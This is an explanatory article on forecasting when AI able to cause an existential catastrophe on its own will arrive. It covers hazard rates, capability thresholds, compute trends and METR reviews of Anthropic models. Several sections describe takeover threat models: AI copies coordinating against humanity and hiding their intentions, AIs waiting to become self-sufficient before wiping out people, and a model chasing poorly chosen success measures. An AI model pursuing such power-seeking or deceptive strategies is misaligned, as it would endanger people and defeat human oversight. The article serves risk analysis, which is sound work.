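# Forecasting when AI could cause an existential catastrophe on its own ("minimal menace" timelines)

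## What is forecast and how a dated distribution works

Minimal menace AI is the least capable AI that could cause an existential catastrophe by its own action, without a human directing it. A minimal menace timeline is a forecast of when such a system will first exist. Since nobody knows the year, forecasters give a probability distribution that divides their belief among the possible dates and the possibility that no such system ever exists.

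"Minimal menace" is not a standard term. Published forecasts usually date a related event, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) or superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people). Anyone who wants a minimal menace forecast therefore has to infer it from forecasts of these other events, which is easy to do badly.

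### The event

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's wording, "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", and counts permanent human disempowerment as one form of it. The definition therefore covers a world in which everyone survives but AI systems hold power permanently, and excludes a war from which civilisation recovers, even if it kills a hundred million people.

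The words "by its own action" exclude misuse. People using a capable but passive AI tool might be able to do damage on this scale before any AI could do it alone, so a forecaster who includes that case should probably give earlier dates.

"Least capable" matters because AI may be able to cause an existential catastrophe before it reaches the usual milestones, such as AGI. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI need not be human-level, general or superintelligent to threaten humanity's existence, and that systems that never reason in a fully general way could conceivably cause extinction. An AGI forecast is therefore not a safe lower bound on when such a threat could arrive. The argument shows only that an earlier arrival is conceivable, not that it is likely, and people disagree a good deal about which abilities would be enough.

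The published threshold closest to minimal menace is probably the one in *Broad Timelines* (Ord 2026). *Broad Timelines* forecasts AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (that is, if it pursued goals its makers did not intend) and that is also doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord's median date is 2038. Minimal menace AI has to meet something like the first condition but not the second. AI cannot meet both conditions before it meets the first, so 2038 is, if anything, too late as an estimate of Ord's median for minimal menace AI.

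The definition also covers systems that could cause a catastrophe but may never do so, because they don't aim to or because people keep them well contained. The arrival date of such a system is therefore different from p(doom), the number that gets the most public attention. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains p(doom) as shorthand for a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The two are easy to confuse on a graph because p(doom) can also be a curve that rises over time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), for example, defines total existential risk as the cumulative probability of a catastrophe over time.

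Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) helps show how an arrival forecast relates to p(doom). Its argument is a chain of claims about the world by 2070. The first is that it will become possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Later claims include that some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, causing more than a trillion dollars in damage, and that humanity will permanently lose control. Carlsmith put about 5% on the whole chain and called the estimate highly unstable. An arrival forecast covers only the first claim, so someone can think dangerous AI is very likely to exist by 2070 and still give a low p(doom) because they doubt the later claims. But they can't coherently think this kind of catastrophe is likely by 2070 if they think such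 AI is unlikely to exist by then, since the AI has to exist before it can cause one.

### Which date

Even among people who agree about the technology, the word "timelines" covers several different dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists six things whose arrival a forecaster might be dating:

1. An AI system with some particular capability exists.
2. AI has some particular effect on the physical world.
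3. The point of no return passes, after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out.
4. AI has taken over AI research and development, with humans effectively out of the loop.
5. AI has visibly taken over and is clearly in charge.
6. Everyone is dead.

The arrival date of minimal menace AI is a date of capability, the top item on the list. Capability is easier to tie to things researchers can measure than the point of no return, which depends on politics, security and luck as well as technology, and which people might not notice passing. Still, there is a decent case for forecasting the point of no return instead. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that it is the date people should care about, because it is when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk.

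Because the forecast is for a capability, its arrival date may fall before or after the point of no return. Kokotajlo thought that point might come on the day a dangerous system is deployed, on the day its training ends, or even years earlier, if less advanced AI has already caused things to go badly wrong. In that last case, planners who rely on the arrival date have less time than they think. The point of no return can also come later than the arrival date, if a dangerous system is kept under guard in a laboratory for years.

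Forecasts called "timelines" can give very different numbers depending on which event they date. Mowshowitz puts the chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027 at a little under half. (This is roughly AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.) In the same post, Mowshowitz calls it realistic but unlikely that humanity passes the full point of no return in 2027.

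A single forecaster's record can also mix forecasts of different events. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI from 2018 to 2026. The November 2020 entry is a 50% chance of the point of no return by 2030. The November 2023 entry is about automating 99% of fully remote jobs, and the April 2025 entry is about the "intelligence explosion", the period in which AI rapidly improves AI. Kokotajlo may well have expected all of these to fall close together, but some of the movement in the series could come from changes in the question.

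### Reading the distribution

The table below is an imaginary forecaster's distribution for the arrival of minimal menace AI. The numbers have no evidence behind them.

| Year | Probability of arrival in this year | Cumulative probability by the end of the year | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 8% | 12% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 12% | 24% | 13.6% |
| 4 | 9% | 33% | 11.8% |
| 5 | 7% | 40% | 10.4% |
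| 6 | 6% | 46% | 10.0% |
| 7 | 5% | 51% | 9.3% |
| 8 | 4% | 55% | 8.2% |
| 9 or later | 30% | 85% | |
| Never | 15% | | |

The second column is the yearly mass, which is the probability the forecaster assigns to the event happening in each year. Adding these values from the top down gives the cumulative distribution, which is the probability that the event has happened by each date. It can level off but never fall.

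The hazard rate is the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. It equals the probability assigned to that year divided by the probability remaining when the year begins. The forecaster assigned 24% to the years before year 4, which leaves 76%, and 9% to year 4 itself, so the hazard rate for year 4 is 9 divided by 76, or 11.8%. For someone who reaches year 4 before any dangerous AI has appeared, the relevant figure is 11.8% rather than 9%.

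Three common summary numbers can be read from the table. The mode, or most likely single year, is year 3. The median, where the cumulative probability reaches 50%, falls in year 7. The 10th percentile falls in year 2 and may be the most useful of the three for deciding how soon to have precautions ready.

The 15% on "never" covers worlds in which the capability is out of reach, people ban it permanently, or some other disaster ends the research. This distribution has no 90th percentile, because the cumulative probability reaches only 85%, and it has no average date either. Dropping the "never" row would change the median. Among only the worlds where the AI arrives, the median is the date when the original cumulative probability reaches 42.5%, which is in year 6 instead of year 7. Two people with identical beliefs can therefore report different medians if one of them assumes, without saying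 so, that arrival is certain.

In this forecast, the most likely year is four years before the median, and at the end of that year there is still a 76% chance that the event has not happened. The most likely year can come this early because each year's probability is the hazard multiplied by the probability that the event has not happened yet, which shrinks over time. With a constant hazard of 10% a year, the first year gets 10%, the second gets 9% (10% of the remaining 90%), and the third gets 8.1%. The first year is the most likely, but the median is year 7.

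The peak can also come late. If the hazard starts low and grows by the same percentage every year forever, the peak comes after the median, with around 63% of the probability before it. Most AI forecasts have a long right-hand tail because the hazard rises for a while and then levels off or declines. That is reasonable if one thinks current methods might succeed soon but might also stall, since each year without an arrival makes it more likely that they have stalled.

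As of March 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast was for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI. As Ord describes the curve, it peaked in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030, and its 80% interval (from the 10th percentile to the 90th) ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, 2026) superseded those dates in November 2026, putting 35–65% on the same milestone before 2028. Ord's point about the shape of the curve still holds: most people would take a summary such as "4 years" to mean "between 3 and 5 years", when the forecaster actually put 10% on the next year and another 10% on dates more than 25 years off.

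Confusing the mode with the median has already caused public misunderstanding. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. When the group published a new model, several newspapers reported that its forecast had moved much later. According to the AI Futures Project, some had compared the old mode with the new median, and others had compared it with the new model's output when every input is set to its median value. That output can differ noticeably from the median of the full distribution.

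Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, a change of about two and a half years. Comparing the new median with the earlier mode of 2027 makes the change look closer to three and a half years. A headline in *The Guardian* also presented this forecast about capability as a forecast about death, announcing a delay to AI's "possible destruction of humanity".

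### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

The imaginary forecaster made up the yearly numbers. Real forecasters often start from a quantity that grows fairly steadily and estimate when it will reach the level the dangerous system needs.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer's computers carry out to train a model. If a thousand chips each perform 10^15 operations a second and run at full speed for a million seconds (about twelve days), they carry out 10^24 operations. The total grows when developers buy more chips, get faster ones or run them for longer.

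Algorithmic progress means getting the same performance from less computation, through better model designs, data or training methods. If a new method matches last year's model with a quarter of the computation, algorithmic efficiency has quadrupled.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year. If a developer trains with ten times as many operations and its algorithms are four times as efficient, it has forty times the effective compute, or about 1.6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more. This unit lets a forecaster state a requirement as one number. If minimal menace AI needed a thousand times today's effective compute, and effective compute grew tenfold each year, the AI would arrive in three years. If the forecaster replaces both figures with ranges, the result is a distribution of dates instead of a single date.

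The requirement is the hard part to estimate because it can't be read directly from data. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, try to estimate it for a milestone they call the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their model originally estimated the effective compute needed for that milestone from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. They call this method serviceable but weak, partly because it is unclear what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would. They have since added estimates based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up engineers. The requirement for minimal menace AI should be even more uncertain, because its approach is harder to observe than that of automated coding.

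### Conditional probability

Extrapolating a trend also assumes that people will let it continue. When Lifland and colleagues forecast in November 2026 that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, they added the condition "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Their forecast is therefore a conditional probability, the probability of arrival in 2027 given that no such slowdown happens.

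To get from there to an overall probability, a forecaster also has to estimate the probability in the other case and how likely each case is. Suppose someone gives minimal menace AI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if there is no deliberate slowdown, and a 20% chance if there is one. Suppose they also think a slowdown is 25% likely. The overall probability is three quarters of 60% plus one quarter of 20%, or 50%. Both the 60% and the 50% accurately describe what this person believes, so a reader who sees only one needs to know whether it assumes no slowdown.

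## Defining the capability threshold

A condition such as "no deliberate slowdown" is only useful if the event being forecast is clearly defined. "AI that could cause an existential catastrophe on its own" isn't yet clear enough, because two people can accept that phrase and have very different systems in mind.

Some of the vagueness comes from the word "could". Strictly speaking, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of overpowering humanity could do so, and by that standard AI may already have crossed the threshold. A forecaster might instead require at least a 10% chance of success if the system tried. The 10% figure is arbitrary, but it lets forecasters who adopt it predict the same thing.

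The threshold also depends on the world around the system. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* points out that the abilities that bring power change as society and technology change. Better computer security would raise the threshold, and putting AI in charge of more factories and weapons would lower it, so a model could cross it without changing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists ability, access to the outside world and weak safeguards among the conditions for AI to cause an existential catastrophe on its own. The simplest rule is probably to judge each system against the world of its time, with the access its developer would normally give it.

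The threshold also depends on the type of catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction as needing a separate argument, because people live in many places and circumstances, and some might survive and adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Permanent disempowerment might not require a disaster. The least capable AI that could disempower humanity may therefore be weaker than the least capable AI that could kill everyone, and since either outcome counts as an existential catastrophe, the easier one determines the arrival date. Gradual disempowerment is a borderline case of AI causing a catastrophe on its own, because much of it would consist of people handing over decisions until they can't take them back. A forecaster should state whether it counts.

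### Ability, planning and an understanding of power

Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI starts from a particular kind of system, which is a good first candidate for the threshold. An "APS system" has three properties:

1. **Advanced capability.** It outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering or military strategy.
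2. **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
3. **Strategic awareness.** Its model of the world is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people, and it uses that model when it plans.

The first property is less demanding than general human-level ability, because the system can be poor at everything outside the chosen tasks. But it has to automate those tasks almost completely, so an AI that beats the best scientists at one part of their job but still needs them for the rest doesn't qualify.

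The other two properties, agentic planning and strategic awareness, exclude some impressive systems. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. Writing an excellent business plan on request doesn't by itself show that a language model is an agentic planner, since the model may not be choosing its words to advance any objective. To test for strategic awareness, Carlsmith suggests asking whether the system could predict the effects of having more computing power, or of trying to stop people turning it off, about as well as a person could.

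The definition doesn't require consciousness, a single unchanging goal, or a single model. Many smaller systems working together can count as one APS system. A system can also count if it plans only after someone gives it a task.

The definition includes planning and awareness because people try to correct accidents. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. Carlsmith argues that an AI that doesn't seek power can do a lot of harm, but only with the power it already has, and it won't fight to keep that power when people step in. That makes it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it became existential.

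The APS threshold is probably too low for minimal menace AI, though. Carlsmith deliberately chose a threshold that was necessary for the danger rather than sufficient, accepting that some APS systems might not be very threatening even in large numbers. Carlsmith had not found a good threshold that was both, and doubted that one exists. A forecast of the first APS system is therefore likely to give too early a date for minimal menace AI.

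The term "advanced capability" is vague about which tasks matter, and how many. Researchers could split it into separate skills and measure each one. That would make the forecast easier to check, but it requires people to agree on which skills are critical, and they don't yet.

### One copy or a population

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity, because there could be so many copies of it. Many other accounts of AI takeover assume a superintelligence that can invent technologies or strategies nobody else could think of.

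The argument depends on the difference between how much computation it takes to train a model and how much it takes to run one. Suppose, for illustration, that training a human-level AI takes 10^30 operations and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so each copy uses about 3 × 10^21 operations a year. The computers that trained the model could then run around 300 million copies for a year each, using the same number of operations as the training did.

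Karnofsky gets a similar figure, several hundred million copies, by applying estimates from a report by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra to a human-level AI built around 2036. That would be more than a thousand times Google's workforce and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The number could then grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more copies on each one.

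The AI in Karnofsky's argument can do more or less anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. He assumes that copies of it coordinate against humanity and leaves the question of why they would to other essays, which makes the argument useful for forecasting capability.

People often object that software has no body and can be switched off. Karnofsky answers that a large, skilled population of AIs could earn money, win human allies and operate machines, and that we would worry about hundreds of millions of hostile experts on another planet even if the internet were their only connection to us. His argument seems to show that the threat would be serious, but not that the AIs would win. They would at first rely on computers and electricity that people control, and the outcome would depend heavily on how long they could hide their intentions.

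Another objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single system could overpower the rest. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among AIs doesn't protect people if the AIs side with one another. That is true, but it means the capability threshold has to include the ability to coordinate. Copies of one model might cooperate fairly easily, but models trained separately by rival companies might not. If they don't, the number of AIs acting together is much smaller than the total number in the world.

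The number of copies also depends on how much computation each one needs. If each copy in the example needed a thousand times as much to work at human level, perhaps because it had to reason at length about every step, the same budget would support about 300,000 copies. A very large company has about that many employees, and nobody expects a group of that size to defeat the rest of the world with ordinary human abilities.

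A forecast has to specify a number of copies as well as a level of ability, because a single copy of a model might be harmless even if a hundred million copies would not be. The dates for the two could be years apart. The sensible choice is the number of copies that the developer, or the AI itself, could realistically run at the time. Minimal menace AI is then a model together with the computers available to run it, so it could arrive when a company opens a new data centre rather than when it finishes training a model.

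### Surviving without people

Cotra has proposed a different milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AIs and machines that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

That requires far more than intelligence, because the AIs would have to repair power stations and replace worn-out chips, which means operating robots, mines and chip factories. Over time they would also need new science to find substitutes for materials that ran out and to cope with pollution from their own industry. In January 2026 Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

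This milestone is useful partly because its definition is hard to loosen. People argue about whether existing models already count as AGI, but nobody thinks today's AI could run a mine and a chip factory alone. The milestone is also closely tied to extinction, because an AI that killed everyone while it still depended on human technicians would soon stop working. An AI with the goal of self-preservation therefore has a reason to wait until it no longer needs them.

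That reason applies only to an AI that cares about surviving. A system whose objective didn't depend on its own survival could, in principle, cause human extinction and then break down. Disempowerment doesn't require self-sufficiency either. Human rulers have always depended on other people to grow their food, and Cotra accepts that AIs might take firm control of the world while people still did essential physical work. Self-sufficiency is therefore probably too demanding a threshold for a forecast that counts permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe.

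The ability to survive without people isn't quite sufficient either, because AIs would also have to defeat people who are alive and fighting back. In practice the gap between the two abilities is probably small, since AIs that ran all of that industry would be in a very strong position.

Self-sufficiency also depends on deployment. AI that could run every part of its supply chain would not meet the milestone if companies kept people in those jobs. Cotra expects companies to automate within a couple of years of being able to. Someone who expects regulation or slow construction to delay them by a decade should forecast self-sufficiency much later, but should not push back their forecast for minimal menace AI by the same amount.

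### Putting the candidates in order

Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), the milestone in Kokotajlo's forecasts, is the most convenient stand-in for minimal menace AI because forecasters already publish dates for it. TED-AI is more capable than Karnofsky's human-level AI, but its definition covers only cognitive tasks, so it could arrive well before the robots and factories that self-sufficiency requires.

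The other threshold is superintelligence. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. That would make superintelligence sufficient for a catastrophe, but it doesn't imply that weaker AI would be safe. *The Problem* also predicts that human-level AI would probably lead to superintelligence quickly, in which case the choice between the two thresholds might change the forecast date very little.

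| Candidate threshold | What has to exist | As a date for minimal menace AI |
|---|---|---|
| APS system | AI that beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, and that plans with an understanding of power | Probably too early |
| Population of human-level AIs | AI that can do almost any remote job, with computers to run a vast number of copies | A little late, if numbers are enough |
| TED-AI | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Somewhat late |
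| Self-sufficient AI population | AIs with the robots and industry to maintain and copy themselves without people | Late, perhaps by years |
| Superintelligence | AI that far surpasses people at everything | Late, by anything from months to years |

The order is a best guess, particularly at the two ends. Superintelligence could come before self-sufficiency if AI research moves faster than construction. Kokotajlo has argued that APS systems will probably arrive before AI that transforms the economy, and perhaps before some versions of AGI. The researcher Matthew Barnett has put them after AGI. Their disagreement is partly about what "AGI" means.

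The biggest dispute is whether something weaker than general human-level AI would be enough. In favour of a low threshold, Sienicki and Sienicki note that limited systems can become hard to control if people deploy them widely or connect them to important decisions. But an AI trying to take power would need a broad range of abilities because it has opponents. If it is brilliant at science but bad at anticipating people, its opponents can exploit that weakness. It also has to keep beating every response, since the catastrophe has to be permanent. I think the threshold lies above the weakest APS systems, but an AI could meet it and still fall short of top experts in many fields that have nothing to do with power.

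A forecaster who can't decide between thresholds can average over them. For example, they might give a 20% chance that an APS system would be enough, a 60% chance that it takes TED-AI, and a 20% chance that it takes self-sufficiency. They might also think that the three have a 10%, 2% and 0% chance, respectively, of existing by some early date. The probability that minimal menace AI exists by then is 20% of 10% plus 60% of 2%, or 3.2%. The weakest threshold contributes more than half of that, though it has a fifth of the weight. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore matters most for the earliest dates in the forecast.

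### Whether human misuse counts

One objection to Carlsmith's definition is that the AI may not need to plan or understand power, because a person could do both. A government or a small group might direct a very capable but passive system step by step and use it to take permanent control, leaving nearly everyone else as powerless as if the AI had acted alone. Accepting this objection would make the forecast date earlier.

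The case fits the definition if we count the person and the AI together, since between them they have all three properties. But the definition then becomes much less useful for forecasting. People have always supplied planning and an understanding of power, so only the AI's capability would be left to forecast.

Carlsmith's point about containment doesn't settle the matter either, because the person using a passive AI will resist attempts to stop it even though the AI itself won't.

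Human misuse of AI is a real danger, but it would become possible at a different date and calls for different precautions. Police, export controls and limits on access can work against people who misuse AI, whereas the danger from a system that acts on its own depends partly on how developers design and train it. People can also direct only so many systems at once, a limit that doesn't apply to AIs that direct themselves. A forecaster who cares about every route to catastrophe should forecast misuse separately and combine the two forecasts, instead of lowering the threshold for minimal menace AI until it covers both.

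It is harder to classify an intermediate case, in which a person tells an AI to take over the world and the AI does all the rest. The AI plainly has the capability, wherever its goal came from. A workable rule is to count a system as minimal menace AI if it supplies the planning and judgement after the first instruction, and to exclude it if it would fail without continuing human guidance.

### Checking that the date has not already passed

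The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that minimal menace AI doesn't exist, because a system capable of causing one might not try to. Tests of what models can do provide better evidence.

Axios reports that the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of experts published in February, found that the AI systems available then could not cause humanity to lose control. AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods without help, gaining access to real-world systems, and acting despite human oversight. But several generations of models have come out since the report.

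A more recent check comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the AI company Anthropic's case that its models posed little risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training (training meant to give a model the goals its makers intend).

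That reason matters more to a minimal menace forecast than the verdict does, because limited capability is the only explanation for low risk that suggests the models were below the threshold. If the risk had been low because they were well behaved or well guarded, they might already have been over it.

But the review is fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, which they called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The review also covers only one company.

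Other METR evaluations support the same conclusion, but by a shrinking margin. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The evaluators still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it pursued poorly chosen measures of success on an open-ended research task.

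METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more private information. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In observations dated September 23, METR (2026) judged a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to be a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that this model could fully automate AI research and development.

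An AI's ability to automate AI research is only indirect evidence about whether it could overpower humanity. The evidence is still fairly good, because an AI that can't manage a research project for several weeks would probably struggle with a much longer plan that people were trying to stop.

METR has for some time argued that the risk from AI models is low because their capabilities are limited. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on this argument for the much weaker Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The argument becomes harder to make with each new model and will eventually be false, so last year's reassurance can't be extended to this year's models without reassessing their capabilities.

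### Where the distribution should start

The evidence supports a low but nonzero probability that minimal menace AI already exists. The probability depends on how likely the reviewers would have been to notice it.

In a made-up example, a forecaster starts with a 5% chance that AI had crossed the threshold by mid-July 2026. If reviewers would judge the risk low 95% of the time when AI had not crossed it, and 40% of the time when it had, their low-risk verdict reduces that chance to about 2%. If they would miss a dangerous system only 5% of the time, the same verdict reduces it to about 0.3%. This difference is why METR's doubts about detection belong in the forecast.

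The forecaster then has to account for the months since the evidence ended. If the probability was 2% in mid-July and the hazard rate is 0.5% a month, the cumulative probability in mid-December is a little over 4%. A curve that starts at zero on the day of publication omits that probability. It also ignores unreleased models, which count even if nobody outside the company hears about them for months.

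The curve may also rise quickly from there. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because nobody knows whether AI that improves AI will suddenly produce systems capable of overpowering humanity. A forecaster who shares that uncertainty shouldn't treat the next year as safe just because the latest models fell short of the threshold.

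The starting probability also depends on the threshold. For self-sufficiency, it can reasonably be very close to zero and stay there for a while, because AIs can't run mines and chip factories that nobody has automated, and outsiders would probably notice the construction. The early probability should be higher for APS systems, because the missing abilities are mostly in software and a single new model could supply them. For minimal menace AI, it should be between the two, and probably closer to that for APS systems, because AI may not need to replace human industry before taking control.

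## Estimating the date from compute and algorithmic progress

To estimate when minimal menace AI will arrive, a forecaster can start with a probability distribution over how much effective compute it needs, in orders of magnitude above what developers use today. The forecaster then projects how much effective compute the largest training run will have in each future year. The probability that the AI has arrived by a given year is the probability that it needs no more than the amount projected for that year. For example, if there is a 30% chance that a thousandfold increase is enough, and effective compute will have grown a thousandfold by 2029, the probability that the AI has arrived by 2029 is 30%.

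Forecasters can take most of the supply side from data. The amount of compute needed is much harder to estimate, and people have tried several ways to estimate it or do without it.

### Counting failed years

In a 2021 report on "semi-informative priors" for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they knew only how much effort researchers had put into building it since 1956 and that they had not yet succeeded.

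The estimate starts with Laplace's rule of succession. If something has failed N times and never succeeded, the rule puts the chance of success on the next try at 1/(N + 2). Counting each year since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which founded the field, as one try, researchers had failed to build AGI 64 times by the end of 2020, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1/66. The chance of failing in all 16 years from 2021 to the end of 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 65/81, or about 80%, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is about 20%.

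But at the time of the Dartmouth workshop, the same rule would have implied an implausibly high chance of AGI, 50% within one year and 91% within ten. Davidson replaced the rule's starting chance with a much lower one, between 1/1000 and 1/100 a year, based on how often other ambitious research goals had succeeded. In the simplest version, a starting chance of 1/300 a year falls to 1/364 after 64 years without AGI, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

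Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, so Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in total researcher-years, or in the compute used in the largest training run, as one attempt. These versions gave an 8% and a 15% chance of AGI by 2036, because both quantities were likely to grow fast. Davidson then combined all three versions, put some weight on AGI being impossible, and reached a central estimate of 8%. Other inputs that Davidson found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

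Nobody can score that 8% estimate until 2036, but it now looks far too low because the method ignores how capable AI already is. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an explainer from a research group that tracks AI trends, listed the same omission as a reason to think the near-term numbers were too high, since AI was then nowhere near AGI. The method's estimates also barely change when the definition of AGI changes slightly, so they can't show how much earlier than AGI minimal menace AI might come.

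Decades of failure to build AGI are not strong evidence against success soon, a modest finding that has held up. In Davidson's framework, a probability below about 5% for AGI by 2036 mostly requires having expected, before anyone began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy estimates how much computation a machine would need for general intelligence. The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so Cotra used it in several ways to guess the amount. These guesses are called "biological anchors".

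The lowest anchor is the computation that one brain performs while growing up. At 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds (about 32 years), that comes to 10^24 operations, only about ten times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The highest is all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution. The blogger Scott Alexander's review, *Biological Anchors* (2022), puts it at 10^41 operations, though his later post gives 10^45.

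Cotra gave most of the weight to the anchors in between, which estimate the compute needed to train a neural network about as big as a brain. That compute is the number of operations the network performs each second, times the seconds of experience in each training example (the horizon), times the number of examples. If one second is enough to tell whether the network did well, each example takes one second of running time. If it takes a year to tell, each example needs 30 million times as much compute, which adds 7.5 OOM to the total. Cotra considered horizons from seconds to years.

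Averaging over the anchors and projecting the supply gave a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. By 2022 Cotra had moved the median to 2040. Her January 2026 forecast was for a more demanding milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, and it implies that her median for transformative AI is now about 2035 or earlier.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander attributes most of the forecast's error to one input. Cotra expected algorithmic efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, but it grew by about 200%. Her main evidence was that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, had halved about every 16 months over seven years. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a system nobody has built. She also said that she had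 spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute in the model grew 3.6x a year, when the true figure was about 10.7x. Alexander puts the required growth at about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes almost 22 years at 3.6x a year and less than 12 at 10.7x. A 2023 version by Davidson, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research, moved the median only from 2053 to 2043. John Crox reran that version in 2025 with Epoch AI's growth figures and got 2030.

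So Cotra's forecast failed mainly on the supply side, which was supposed to be easier to predict. It was also overconfident. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had pointed out that the model used single values for growth rates where it should have used ranges. Nearly all of the spread in the dates came from uncertainty about how much compute was needed, and the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

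### The direct approach

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the "direct approach", which estimates the compute needed from language models instead of brains. A language model learns by predicting text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. As training compute grows, the loss falls along a fairly regular curve towards a floor above zero, because human writing is partly unpredictable.

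The gap between the loss and the floor determines how quickly a perfect judge could tell the model's writing from a person's. Suppose each word provides 0.01 units of evidence, and the judge needs 2.3 units to become ten times as confident that a machine wrote the text. The judge then needs about 230 words, or 460 if developers halve the gap. If each halving of the gap takes a hundred times the compute, so does each doubling of the length at which the model can pass for human.

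The forecaster then picks a relevant length of text, such as that of a scientific paper. If people couldn't tell a model's writing from a scientist's over that length, the model could presumably do much of the scientist's written work. The compute needed for such a model is a rough upper limit on the compute needed for that work, because a system may be able to do the work well without imitating scientists. Human judges are also much worse than ideal ones at telling the two apart, which lowers the estimate further.

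It is hard to say how well this has fared. Since late 2024, a lot of progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model to solve problems with checkable answers, and those gains largely don't show up in text-prediction loss. Benjamin Todd's *The Case for AGI by 2030* (2025) reports that GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on a set of PhD-level science questions. o1, which OpenAI made by applying reinforcement learning to the related GPT-4o, got 70%. The upper limit could still be correct, but it may be too loose to help much because it ignores the main recent source of improvement.

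### How fast effective compute is growing

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4x to 6x), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Training costs have grown 3.5x a year, and AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2x, close to the measured growth in compute, so higher spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth, measured in orders of magnitude.

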